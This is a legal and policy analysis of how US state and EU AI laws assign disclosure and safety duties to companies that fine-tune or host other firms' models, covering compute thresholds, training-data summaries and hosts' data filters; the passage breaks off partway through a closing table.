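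Other parts of the TFAIA are better evidence. The legislature wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It also told California's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year so that "frontier developer" applies to developers of frontier models "who are themselves at the frontier". An insurer that tunes a model to sort claims is not at the frontier. When it makes those recommendations, the department must consider how well people can tell, before they begin training, whether the law will cover them. If the original model's compute counted toward a customer's total, a customer tuning a closed model often could not tell, because the vendor may not have published the figure.

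Under the own-compute reading, however, a frontier model can have no frontier developer. Suppose the original developer used 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP and another company adds 6 × 10^24. The total is 1.01 × 10^26, so the finished model is a frontier model. But neither company used enough compute to be its frontier developer, so nobody has to publish anything about it. If the second company inherits the original developer's compute, the second company is responsible. Courts have to construe the TFAIA liberally, which gives an enforcer some support for counting inherited compute.

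Commentary has not settled whether a company that fine-tunes another company's model must count the compute the first company used. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, a policy think tank's explanation of the law, describes the threshold as including "cumulative compute from both initial training and subsequent fine-tuning or modifications". That is a fair account of how to count a model's compute, but it does not address cases where different companies did the training and the fine-tuning.

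The own-compute reading is better, mainly because the definition of a developer refers to a person's own use of compute and because the legislature meant to cover companies at the frontier. A business with more than $500 million in revenue that tunes a very large model still has some reason for caution. The issue matters much less to small tuners because, even if the original model's compute counted toward theirs, they would owe only the basic transparency report, incident reports and truthful statements, and the main penalties would not apply to them. In that case, someone who spent a few dollars removing a frontier model's refusals would have to publish a release date and a list of supported languages, but would not have to describe any safeguards.

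An official answer could come soon. The California Department of Technology's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, although the legislature would have to adopt them. New York's new AI office could settle the question for that state itself, because it can make rules to implement the act.

### How the two laws differ

The main differences are in enforcement and in what regulators can add later:

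| | California (TFAIA) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline for critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has facts to reasonably believe, that one occurred |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
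| Maximum penalty for a large developer | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Who seeks that penalty | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Level of detail in the framework | How the developer "approaches" each subject | "In detail", how it "handles" each subject |

A harmful tuning job could lead to an incident report if the tuned model contributed to an actual catastrophe. Unauthorised modification of a frontier model's weights is also reportable if it results in death or injury. This describes a break-in better than a paid tuning job, but a vendor might have to consider whether a customer's changes were unauthorised if its terms forbade them. Both states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws, so the public would not see the report in either case. California will publish anonymised, aggregated information each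 year from January 2027, and New York will start a year later.

New York also requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement, renew it every two years and help pay for the office's work. The statement lists the company's owners, addresses and contacts. The statute does not require it to cover safeguards, though the office sets the form and can ask for other information. The office will publish a list of the companies that have filed, so the public will know which developers accept that the law applies to them.

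New York's rule-making power could matter more for fine-tuning than anything now in either statute. The office "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" if it decides that they would help safety and transparency. A rule requiring developers to publish how they vet tuning customers, screen those customers' data and test the results would fit that description well. Power to "consider" a requirement may not by itself include power to impose one, but the same section also authorises the office to adopt rules implementing the act. The TFAIA gives no California agency a comparable power over what developers publish.

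### Federal pre-emption

Congress could override both laws. California's TFAIA provides that it does not apply to the extent that federal law pre-empts it, and federal law could displace New York's law whether or not it has a similar clause. By late November 2026, Congress had several proposals before it but had not enacted a replacement.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released a draft bill. It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers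 of advanced AI.

That wording would have raised a separate dispute about fine-tuning. A state rule on how developers train frontier models regulates development, but a rule on what a company must tell the public about a service it sells looks more like consumer protection, even when the service consists of training models. The framework duties in the two state laws include both kinds of rule.

Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with five original cosponsors, including Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill would set uniform national standards, with duties that vary by developer size and include model cards, risk-management frameworks, incident reports and independent audits. An auditor could check whether a tuning filter works, which a reader of a published framework cannot do.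 Trahan released a summary of an updated version on 19 November, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a September draft of a Senate bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Senate talks had stalled by the end of that month, and *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether senators could introduce a bill before the November election. Developers therefore still have to comply with California's law and prepare for New York's.

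## Which US state laws require disclosure from someone who modifies an existing model?

Since January 2026, California's training-data transparency act, AB 2013, has applied to people who fine-tune a generative AI model and offer the result to the public, however little computing they use. They must publish a description of their data but don't have to describe any fine-tuning safeguards. Colorado's rule on modified systems takes effect on 1 January 2027 and mostly requires documents for business customers. Another California bill, SB 1047, would have placed much heavier duties on anyone who fine-tuned a frontier model on a very large scale, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

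### Who is a developer under AB 2013?

*California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (AGORA, 2024) defines a developer as a person, company or public agency that "designs, codes, produces, or substantially modifies" an AI system or service for members of the public to use. A substantial modification is a new version or other update that "materially changes its functionality or performance, including the results of retraining or fine tuning". The act also defines training to include fine-tuning by the developer. So fine-tuning can make someone a developer, and the data they must describe then includes the data they used for fine-tuning.

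The change has to be material. Firms usually pay for tuning because they want the model to perform differently, so most commercial jobs probably qualify, though one that only standardises date formats might not. The system must also be for public use. The act doesn't cover an insurer whose own staff use a tuned model to sort claims, but it probably covers a firm whose customers type questions into a tuned chatbot.

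The act has no size threshold and no general exemption for open-weight releases (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). It exempts only systems whose sole purpose is security and integrity or operating aircraft in the national airspace, and defence or national security systems available only to a federal body. The law firm Goodwin (2025) warned that the wording on fine-tuning could extend the act to "a vast array of businesses" that use leading models in their products. Pillsbury, another law firm, also thought the act could cover service providers who fine-tune an existing model.

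### What a small firm would have to post

Suppose a firm with four employees runs an online forum for gardeners. It uses a cloud company's service to tune an open-weight model on 8,000 questions and answers about plants, 5,000 of them from the forum and 3,000 written by another AI model. It then sells the result to Californians as a gardening chatbot. Before it launches, it must post a high-level summary on its own website covering twelve topics:

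| Topic | What the firm might write |
|---|---|
| Sources or owners of the data | Our forum, and a named AI model |
| How the data serves the system's purpose | It teaches the model to answer gardening questions |
| Number of data points | 8,000 (a range would do) |
| Types of data points | Questions with written answers |
| Copyright, trademarks and patents | Forum members own the copyright in their posts |
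| Whether the firm bought or licensed the data | Licensed through the forum's terms of use |
| Personal information | Some posts mention where the writer lives |
| Aggregate consumer information | None |
| Cleaning or other processing, and its purpose | We removed names and duplicate questions |
| When the data was collected | 2019 to 2026 |
| When development first used it | March 2026 |
| Synthetic data | Yes, 3,000 examples |

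A reader can't learn from any of this whether the cloud company vets its customers, screens their files or tests tuned models. The closest item is the one on cleaning, which would require the firm to mention deleting posts that recommended banned pesticides. But that item covers only what the developer did to the data, and the developer here is the firm. If the cloud company's filter checks the file and passes it unchanged, the firm has no cleaning to report.

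The summary might also have to cover safety testing, because the act's definition of training includes "testing" by the developer. If the firm tried 200 dangerous requests on its tuned model, those requests are arguably a dataset used to train the system, and the summary would have to cover them. Readers could then infer that the firm had tested whether the model refuses such requests, but not how well it did. If only the cloud company ran such a test, the firm's summary would not have to mention it.

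The law is less clear on whether the firm must also describe the original model's training data. The main duty covers data "used by the developer to train" the system, which suggests the firm need only describe its own 8,000 examples. However, the list of topics begins with datasets used in the system's "development", which could include everything the original developer used. The narrower reading is better, since a small firm usually cannot find out what a large developer trained on. A cautious firm could name the original model and link to its developer's summary.

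The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group that supports the law, argues in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* that removing certain training data is probably the best safeguard against misuse for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and that outsiders can't check whether this was done without disclosure. This is a decent argument for disclosure by the original developer, although a high-level summary may be too general to show whether the data was removed. The argument is weaker for modifiers, because tuning on harmless data can accidentally weaken a model's refusals. The gardening firm could therefore describe its data fully and honestly without giving readers any reason to suspect a problem.

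### xAI's lawsuit and compliance so far

xAI, which has since become SpaceXAI, sued California over AB 2013 on 29 December 2025, three days before the first deadline. It argues that the law compels speech in breach of the First Amendment, takes its trade secrets without compensation and is too vague. On 4 March 2026 a federal district judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to block enforcement while the case proceeds.

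According to the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), Bernal thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, which governments may regulate more freely than political speech. Bernal saw "a distinct possibility", but not a likelihood, that xAI would eventually win on this point. xAI also asked whether it must make disclosures for systems that others developed and it had "optimized", but Bernal did not answer because xAI had not shown that it had any. The gardening firm is in roughly the position xAI asked about, so it cannot yet rely on a ruling about how much it must disclose.

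The Ninth Circuit appeals court heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had published no decision by 28 November, Popular AI reported. The duty to publish remains in force. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, but one judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports legal experts' view that a broad ruling could nullify other disclosure laws too. The publication duties in the TFAIA and the RAISE Act would be obvious candidates for the next challenge.

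OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have posted summaries of their training data. OpenAI's summary sorts the data for all its systems into a few broad groups, such as public material, partner data, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. A summary like that doesn't show what changed when the company retrained a particular model. All three companies are large developers that train their own models, and it is much harder to tell how many small firms have posted anything about the models they fine-tune.

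A small firm that ignores AB 2013 probably runs little immediate risk. The act contains no penalties of its own. A state Assembly committee expected enforcement through California's Unfair Competition Law, and the state's Justice Department has requested money to monitor compliance, according to Popular AI.

### Colorado's rule on modified systems

Neither version of Colorado's AI law is in operation in December 2026. The state passed a broad act on "high-risk" AI systems in 2024 but never implemented it, according to Zweifel-Keegan (2026) in *A view from DC*. xAI challenged that act too, and the US Justice Department joined the case on its side in April 2026. Three days later a federal magistrate judge stayed enforcement, according to LawFuel. Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement on 14 May.

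Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, though some of its rule-making provisions took effect immediately. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) noted that xAI's lawsuit could still delay the start. The attorney general's draft rules of October kept the January date, though a cover letter promised to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations". That promise does not bind later enforcement decisions, an objection Crenshaw (2026) raised for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. The Chamber wants a delay of at least twelve months.

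The current law keeps the phrase "intentional and substantial modification" from the 2024 act but defines it differently. In the 2024 act, it meant a deliberate change that created a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination. It now means a deliberate change that causes a "material change to the system's intended, documented, advertised, configured, or contracted use".

The new act covers technology that processes personal data and materially influences decisions about people in education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential government services. It excludes a general chatbot if nobody markets or configures it for such decisions and its acceptable use policy forbids them. If a company tunes that chatbot to score rental applicants and sells it to landlords, the company becomes a developer under the act, regardless of how much compute the tuning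 used. The firm that built the chatbot is not a developer of the scoring tool if the two companies are unaffiliated. Responsibility therefore passes to the modifier, much as it can under Article 25 of the EU's AI Act.

The new developer must give each landlord a statement of the tool's intended uses and known harmful uses, the categories of its training data (as far as the developer knows them), its known limitations and risks, and instructions for monitoring it and for human review. If the developer later retrains the tool in a way likely to affect its scores, it must tell the landlords within a reasonable time. It must also notify them of changes to "risk mitigation". The developer can put these notices in public release notes if it alerts each landlord directly, but it doesn't have to publish anything.

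If the developer knows that tuning made the tool less reliable for some applicants, it should disclose that as a known limitation. The act does not require it to describe how the tuning service screened the data. Training a chatbot to stop refusing to help with weapons does not make anyone a developer in Colorado, because that change is unrelated to decisions about people. A company that tunes a model only for its own decisions is not a developer either, although it may have to notify the people affected.

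### SB 1047 and very large fine-tuning jobs

SB 1047 passed both houses of California's legislature in August 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of over $100 million, and models made by fine-tuning one of these with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP at a cost of over $10 million. Whoever did that fine-tuning would have become the developer of a new covered model.

SB 1047's figure of 3 × 10^25 FLOP is more than two million times the compute of the earlier job on 30 million tokens. It is 30 per cent of the compute of an original model trained with 10^26 FLOP, which is close to the European Commission's one-third criterion. But because the figure was fixed, it would have been only 3 per cent for a model trained with 10^27 FLOP.

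A modifier above the threshold would have had the same duties as the original developer. It would have had to write a safety and security protocol and publish it with redactions, be able to shut the model down, get a yearly outside audit from 2026, and take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties and comparable disasters.

Below the threshold, responsibility would have stayed with the original developer, whose duty of care also covered modified copies. The developer's protocol would have had to describe in detail how its tests assessed the risks of later modifications, which the bill defined to include fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards. A vendor that sold fine-tuning of a covered model would have had to publish at least a redacted account of how it tested for those risks. The TFAIA does not require this as directly.

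The bill also placed duties on operators of large computing clusters, defined as networked machines with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. When a customer used enough computing to train a covered model, the operator had to identify the customer and the purpose of the work, assess whether the customer intended to train such a model, keep records for the attorney general and be able to shut the work down. A tuning service could vet its customers in a similar way, but ordinary tuning uses too little computing to have triggered these duties. In theory, a cluster of the minimum size could finish the 30-million-token job in about an eighth of a second.

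OpenAI, Google and Meta argued against the bill, and supporters of open-weight models feared that developers would be held responsible for changes made by others. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. The first objection has some force against the fine-tuning threshold, which few modifiers would have met, but less against the bill as a whole, because the original developer would still have had to guard against cheap modifications of its model.

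The TFAIA kept incident reports, whistleblower protection and the idea of a published safety document. It dropped the audits, the shutdown requirement, the duty of care, the duties on computing clusters and the separate category for fine-tuned models. It requires a new report for a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model but leaves the developer to decide what that means.

### Function, risk or compute

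The choice of trigger largely decides which modifiers a law covers:

| Modification | Changed function or performance (AB 2013) | Changed use (Colorado, from 2027) | New discrimination risk (Colorado's 2024 act) | Compute (SB 1047) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gardening chatbot | Probably | No | No | No |
| Public chatbot with its refusals trained away | Probably | No | No | No |
| Chatbot tuned to score tenants | Yes, if the public can use it | Yes | Probably | No |
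| Frontier model tuned with 3 × 10^25 FLOP | Yes, if the public can use it | Only if its use changes | Only if the tuning creates that risk | Yes, if it cost over $10 million |

A compute threshold is the easiest trigger to calculate, but it would not cover a chatbot whose refusals have been removed. A risk trigger could cover that chatbot if the law named the right risk, which Colorado's 2024 act did not. The act's "reasonably foreseeable" standard is still worth copying because a modifier could not avoid it by declining to test, but a small firm may not know which risks a court would later call foreseeable.

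AB 2013's trigger is the easiest for a small firm to apply, because the firm knows whether it tuned the model to perform differently. The trigger also covers thousands of harmless projects, which is tolerable only because the duty is light. Most gardening firms could write a page about their data, though few could afford the yearly audit in SB 1047. California could also require a line on that page saying whether anyone tested the model's refusals after tuning, and adding it would cost the firm very little.

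## Which duties reach companies that host and fine-tune models made by others?

A company that fine-tunes models made by others has few disclosure duties under AI law. The EU's AI Act and the state frontier laws place their main duties on whoever built the model, which is usually not the host. However, Article 25(4) of the AI Act may require a host to tell certain customers how it tests their models, and the EU's Digital Services Act may require it to publish figures on the training files it rejects.

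### Who "develops" the tuned model?

A provider under the AI Act either develops a model or has one developed, then markets it under its own name. In a hosted fine-tuning job, the customer supplies the data and the host supplies the software and computers, so either could plausibly be the developer.

The European Commission gives an example close to fine-tuning a model for a customer. If one company has another develop a model on its behalf and then markets the model, the first company is the provider. By that reasoning, a software firm that sells a tuned support chatbot under its own brand is the provider, and the host that tuned it is the firm's contractor. If the host instead tunes a model for legal drafting and sells it under its own name, the host would be the provider, because it both develops and markets the model.

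When a company hosts and fine-tunes an open-weight model for a customer, the customer is the better candidate for the modifier unless the host markets the result itself. The Act expressly counts a company that "has" a model developed, and those words would have little effect if the contractor with the computers always counted instead. One could extend the Commission's footnote on control of the weights to argue that the host is the modifier because it keeps the tuned weights on its servers. But the footnote is less help here than with a closed-model vendor, because it concerns the choice between the original provider and someone downstream, and the host and its customer are both downstream.

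Most fine-tuning jobs fall far below the one-third criterion, so nobody becomes the provider of a new model and the answer makes no practical difference. In an example from CMS, a company that modestly tunes a model for its own branded chatbot remains the provider of an AI system only. The answer matters for very large jobs. It also matters under the rules for AI systems, because those rules have no compute threshold.

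### An open-weight host

A host that fine-tunes an open-weight model for paying customers does not become the original model's provider by copying it to its servers, because the developer has normally already placed the model on the EU market by uploading it to a public repository.

An exception applies when a developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded the EU from the distribution and use of its model. The Commission then treats the company that builds the model into a system and sells that system in the EU as the model's provider. A host that offered such a model through its own chat website could therefore have to document the whole model, even if it had not trained any of it. If the model carried systemic risk, the host would also have to assess and mitigate that risk. It is less clear that a tuning service with no finished product around the model would count as a system.

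Outside that exception, the host has no duty to tell the AI Office how it vets customers or screens their data. The developer cannot supply this information because it does not see what happens on the host's machines, and the open-source exemption may free it from most documentation duties. A firm that builds on a model can lodge a complaint with the AI Office about a model provider's breach of the Act, but it cannot use that procedure against a host that is not a provider.

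### A cloud company that tunes another firm's closed model

When a closed model is tuned, as when Microsoft tunes OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the modifier could be the developer, the cloud company or the customer. If the cloud company tunes the model on the developer's behalf, the tuning is part of the original model's lifecycle, and the developer must update the model's documentation to cover it. If the cloud company sells tuning to customers as its own service, the tuning looks like a downstream modification.

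It is hard to determine which company a duty applies to by asking who controls the model's weights. The cloud company stores the weights on its servers, but its contract with the developer may limit what it can do with them. Outsiders would probably have to read that contract to work out who controls the weights in the relevant sense.

For a systemic-risk model, the developer's duties partly make up for the uncertainty. A developer that has signed the Code of Practice must consider how it distributes the model when it chooses its mitigations, which would clearly include distribution through a cloud company that sells tuning. This implies that its Model Report should either describe the cloud company's safeguards or explain why the risk is acceptable without them. The developer would need the cloud company's help to write that. Microsoft has signed the Code, but a signatory's commitments cover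 its own models, so signing does not oblige Microsoft to report on OpenAI's.

### A site that stores and distributes tuned models

The Commission's guidelines are clearest about repositories. A developer that uploads a model to a repository remains the model's provider, so the repository does not have to produce documentation, a training-data summary or a Model Report.

That leaves a gap for lightly tuned models. Someone who uses a little compute to train away a model's refusals and uploads the result will usually not count as a provider either. The original developer still has duties for the model it released, but it did not make the altered version and may not know it exists. Thousands of people could download that version without anyone having to document what changed.

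### Do many small jobs ever add up?

A large host's fine-tuning jobs could add up to a third of the original model's training compute. That would take about 170,000 jobs like the earlier one on 30 million tokens. The 18,000 organisations that used Azure OpenAI in late 2023 would exceed that number if each ran ten such jobs on the same model.

The guidelines contain no rule for adding these jobs together. Their criterion compares the compute used for "the modification" with the compute used to train the original model. Each customer's job produces a separate tuned model, so the other jobs do not add to the modification of any one of the 180,000 models in this example.

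When the European Commission estimates whether a model carries systemic risk, it counts the compute used to train weights that a company later merges into that model. A host that merged many customers' versions would therefore have to count the compute used to train all of them. Few customers would want their versions merged, because the resulting model could expose what each customer had trained into its version.

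Counting each fine-tuning job separately is a sensible way to identify new models but a less sensible way to find the companies whose safeguards matter most, since a weak filter at a host with 180,000 jobs affects far more models than the same filter at a host with ten. The Code of Practice comes closest to addressing this by listing the number of business users as a possible source of systemic risk, but that item guides the model's provider and does not bind the host.

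### Suppliers to high-risk AI systems

Article 25(4) applies more directly to hosts. It requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers. The article does not mention fine-tuning by name (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 25*, the Commission's online edition). But recital 88, which explains which suppliers the legislators had in mind, includes those that provide services for "model training, model retraining, model testing and evaluation" (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 88*, a law firm's copy), a description that fits fine-tuning services well.

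The article exempts tools and services that a supplier makes accessible to the public under a free and open-source licence. A company that hosts an open-weight model cannot rely on this exemption merely because the model is free, because the company sells a commercial service. The exemption also does not cover general-purpose models themselves.

Suppose a firm uses a host to tune an open-weight model to rank job applicants, and so becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The firm would have good reason to ask the host for the results of any tests on the tuned model. It might also ask whether the host added safety examples to the training data, because the firm has to account for the data behind its system. It would have a weaker claim to know how the host vets other customers or whether the host's filter looks for weapons research, since these have little to do with ranking applicants.

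Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, would draw a similar line. A supplier would have to provide only what the customer needs for a specific duty under the Act, but the customer could ask more about inputs that do more to shape the system's risks. Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour considerably, so a tuning host should have to answer more questions than a company that only stores files. The paper is part of the CERRE series mentioned earlier, which had support or input from Microsoft.

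A cloud company that tunes another firm's closed model may not know how the developer trained the model's refusals. Article 25(4) seems to provide for a separate agreement between the high-risk provider and each supplier, but the cloud company's customer may have no contract with the developer. Schnurr recommends instead that the customer ask the cloud company for information and the cloud company ask the developer. The article gives little detail on what the developer would then owe the cloud company, and Schnurr wants official guidance on this.

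Schnurr also argues that the duty should arise only where a supplier has a direct contract concerning the high-risk system. This would normally exempt a storage site if a firm had only downloaded a model from it. Suppliers could also avoid the duty by ruling out high-risk uses in their terms, unless they had accepted such a use or advertised their product for it. Article 25(4) contains neither limit. On when a system counts as high-risk, Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that the Commission's draft guidelines would not accept a blanket ban in the terms of service if the marketing or examples suggested high-risk uses. A host that forbids hiring uses could therefore undermine its own ban by advertising a tutorial on tuning a model to rank CVs.

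During negotiations over the July 2026 amendment, MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported that parliamentary officials wanted to extend the duties in Article 25(4) to providers of general-purpose models and make breaches punishable. The final text, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adds "AI model" to the list of supplies. Breaches can now lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for smaller companies. None of this applies before December 2027. Hosts make their disclosures to their customers under contract.

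### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act is the EU's 2022 law on companies that carry or store other people's content online. It doesn't mention fine-tuning, but it could require some hosts to publish more about their data filters than the AI Act does.

The law defines hosting as storing information that a user provides, at that user's request. Its recitals give cloud computing as an example. A site that stores tuned models for others to download clearly qualifies as hosting, and because it also distributes them to the public, it is an "online platform" with extra duties. A fine-tuning service probably qualifies as hosting too, because it stores customers' training files and often their tuned weights. The provider's best counter-argument is that customers pay it to process data and that storage is incidental.

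If the service does count as hosting, it must publish terms that explain any restrictions on what customers may upload and the tools it uses to enforce them, including automated ones. It must also publish a report at least once a year on its content moderation, which the law defines to include detecting uploaded material that breaks the service's own rules. A filter that rejects training files for violent or sexual content seems to fit that definition. The report would have to give the number of restrictions the service imposed, by type, describe the automated tools and their purpose, and include indicators of their accuracy and possible error rate.

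An error rate for a data filter would be far more informative than a statement that the service screens data. But the argument for requiring one has weaknesses. Legislators were thinking mainly of posts, videos and shop listings, and a company might argue that refusing to start a private tuning job is not moderation. Very small companies need not publish the report. The law also covers only what customers supply, so it probably excludes tests of the tuned model and filters on its answers, because the service's own machines produce those answers.

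A hosting service must also give reasons when it suspends all or part of its service because a user's material breaks its rules. This might help customers like the one who complained that OpenAI had rejected a clean file. Refusing one job is arguably a partial suspension. If so, an EU customer could at least learn which rule the file had supposedly broken and whether software had made the decision.

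The Digital Services Act does not require hosts to look for harmful files, and it forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor what users store. A host that does not filter files would have no filter to report on. But if a host learns of information suggesting a serious crime that threatens someone's life or safety, it must promptly inform the police or judicial authorities. A training file that revealed plans for an attack could trigger that duty, although the public would not see the report.

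### The ban on sexual abuse material and non-consensual images

The AI Act's new ban on certain systems that generate this material applies from 2 December 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that the ban covers images, video and audio, so a host that tunes only text models is unlikely to be affected.

If a system's purpose is not to produce the material, the ban applies to the company that markets it only if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result "without requiring significant technical modification" and the safeguards are inadequate. Customers who use a system to make the material also breach the ban.

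The amendment does not define "significant technical modification", so it is unclear whether fine-tuning counts as one. Suppose a website lets people upload fifteen photographs of someone and tunes an image model to produce new pictures of that person. The ban is better read as requiring the website's safeguards to work after tuning, because it takes account of a system's "user-facing functionalities", and these seem to include a tuning feature that is built into the product and only asks the user to fill in a form. If tuning is instead a significant modification, the website could argue that it complies because its untuned model is safe.

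A host that sells an image service under its own name is likely to be the system's provider and must have those safeguards. If a customer builds its own branded app on a model the host has tuned, the customer is more likely to be the provider. The host could still be in breach if it also put the system on the market. A company that only rents out computers is even less likely to be the provider.

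The ban may not apply to a storage site, because it covers placing a system on the market, putting it into service and using it, but does not mention passing on a system that someone else has already placed on the market. A file of model weights also may not be a complete AI system. Under the Digital Services Act, however, if distributing a particular tuned model is illegal, anyone can notify the site, and the site can lose its protection from liability if it knows about the model and fails to act quickly. Its yearly report would then include the number of such notices and what it did about them.

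The European Parliament and Council mention safeguards such as usage restrictions and abuse detection, and suggest that a provider that keeps control through a platform could track and report methods of misuse. They do not require the provider to publish any of this. The public might learn more from enforcement, because the AI Office must publish its decisions when it finds a breach. But the Office's exclusive powers over AI systems mainly cover those built by the same corporate group as the underlying model, along with systems in very large online platforms and search engines. A host that fine-tunes another company's model will usually answer to national authorities.

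There is little official guidance. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, notes that the Commission's February 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices do not cover the new bans.

### Hosts under California's and New York's frontier laws

On the better reading of the disputed rule on counting compute, a host that has trained no frontier model is not a frontier developer under either state's law, so it does not have to publish a framework or a transparency report. Its customers' jobs would not be added together, because the threshold applies to the training of a single model. Even if they were, a host would need about eight million jobs of the size above to reach 10^26 FLOP.

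Some cloud companies may be frontier developers because of models they trained themselves, but this does not extend their duties to other companies' models. A cloud company's framework has to cover its own frontier models, and the ban on misleading statements concerns catastrophic risk from those models. If the company falsely claimed to test every fine-tuned version of someone else's model, general consumer or competition law would probably apply instead.

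The developer of a closed frontier model remains responsible for its own disclosures. Letting a cloud company's customers modify the model is a form of deployment, so the developer's assessment should cover the risk. A large developer could mention the cloud company's safeguards in its framework, but the laws do not clearly require this, and they give the developer no right to demand details from the cloud company.

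### Federal plans to identify cloud customers

The US Department of Commerce proposed in January 2024 that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The identity checks were based on a 2021 executive order, and the reporting requirement was based on President Biden's October 2023 order on AI. President Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, and the department had issued no final rule by late 2025.

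The proposal would have affected fine-tuning less than its aims suggest. It covered cloud services on which customers can run software of their choice, so a managed tuning service that runs only the host's training program might not have qualified. Ordinary tuning jobs would also have been much too small to count as training a large model. Companies would have reported to the department, so the public and other customers would not have learned how a host vets people. California's SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have required similar checks on customers of large computing clusters, but again only for very large training runs.

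### Should the law bind hosts directly?

The main argument for placing duties on hosts is that the host is often the only company able to act before any harm occurs. It receives the training data, runs the job and can test the result before the customer uses it. The developer of an open-weight model can do none of this. Hosts are also easier to supervise than customers because there are far fewer of them. CERRE (2025) describes cloud and model platforms as intermediaries that the AI Act "barely contemplates", although they could be pivotal for monitoring risks and sharing information. It proposes reorienting the Act towards "value-chain neutrality", with more cooperation between companies after a product's release.

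Hosts can argue that they provide neutral infrastructure. This is a good argument for a company that rents out bare computers and cannot see what its customers run on them. It is weaker for a managed service that chooses the training method, checks the file format and operates the finished model. A law could treat the two kinds of company differently, but this might drive customers with bad intentions to rented computers, where they could tune an open-weight model without any checks. Such a law would do more to help honest customers who weaken a model by accident.

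Cost is a more serious objection. Schnurr warns that suppliers with many customers could receive large numbers of broad requests under Article 25(4), and that some might stop serving high-risk fields such as medicine, where AI could do a lot of good. Requiring suppliers to publish one description of the service's safeguards would cost them much less than requiring them to answer each customer separately. Schnurr, too, favours publishing general information that is not sensitive.

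Training files can contain patient records, trade secrets or private messages, so customers may reasonably object to a rule that makes hosts read their files or pass them to a regulator. The objection is weaker against automatic screening, which Microsoft already does, and has almost no force against a duty to say whether screening takes place. Schnurr suggests that a trusted third party could check sensitive details, such as known ways around a filter, and assure customers without revealing them. The AI Office could include this arrangement in the voluntary contract terms that Article 25 allows it to recommend. One independent test of a host's filter could then serve all its high-risk customers.

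### How each law applies to the three arrangements

| Law | Open-weight host | Cloud company tuning another firm's closed model | Site storing tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act duties for general-purpose models | Usually none, unless it markets a heavily modified model as its own or sells a system built on a model whose developer excluded the EU | Usually none; a developer that signed the Code should address cloud tuning in its report to the AI Office if the model carries systemic risk | None |
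| AI Act, Article 25(4), from December 2027 at the earliest | Must agree what information a high-risk customer receives | The same, and may need information from the developer | Unclear; none on Schnurr's approach unless it has a contract concerning the system |
| Digital Services Act | Probably must publish its upload rules and, unless very small, figures on rejected files | The same | Must publish its rules and, unless very small, figures on notices and removals |
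| Ban on abuse material and non-consensual images | Needs safeguards if it markets an image, video or audio system; no duty to publish them | The same | Probably not covered directly, but must act on notices of illegal models to keep its liability protection |
| TFAIA and RAISE Act | None on the better reading | None for the other firm's model; the developer's published framework may mention cloud tuning | None |

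## What have companies published, and what have regulators asked for, since the duties began?

The AI Office sent its first formal questions to model providers in August 2026. None of the questions reported so far mentions fine-tuning, though some are broad enough to cover it. The answers are confidential, so customers and researchers still depend mostly on what a company chooses to publish about its fine-tuning safeguards.

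### Reading a framework that does not mention tuning

Regulators' public statements do not show whether OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta or Mistral discuss customer tuning in the documents they publish under the TFAIA or the Code of Practice. Only the documents themselves can show that. A reader who finds no mention of tuning in one of them also needs to know what customers could tune at the time. For four of the companies, the tuning arrangements described earlier help to answer that:

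| Company | What customers can tune, with dates | What it would mean if the framework did not mention tuning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Existing customers can start jobs until 6 January 2027; new organisations could not join after 7 May 2026 | A possible gap, if any of the tunable models is a frontier model |
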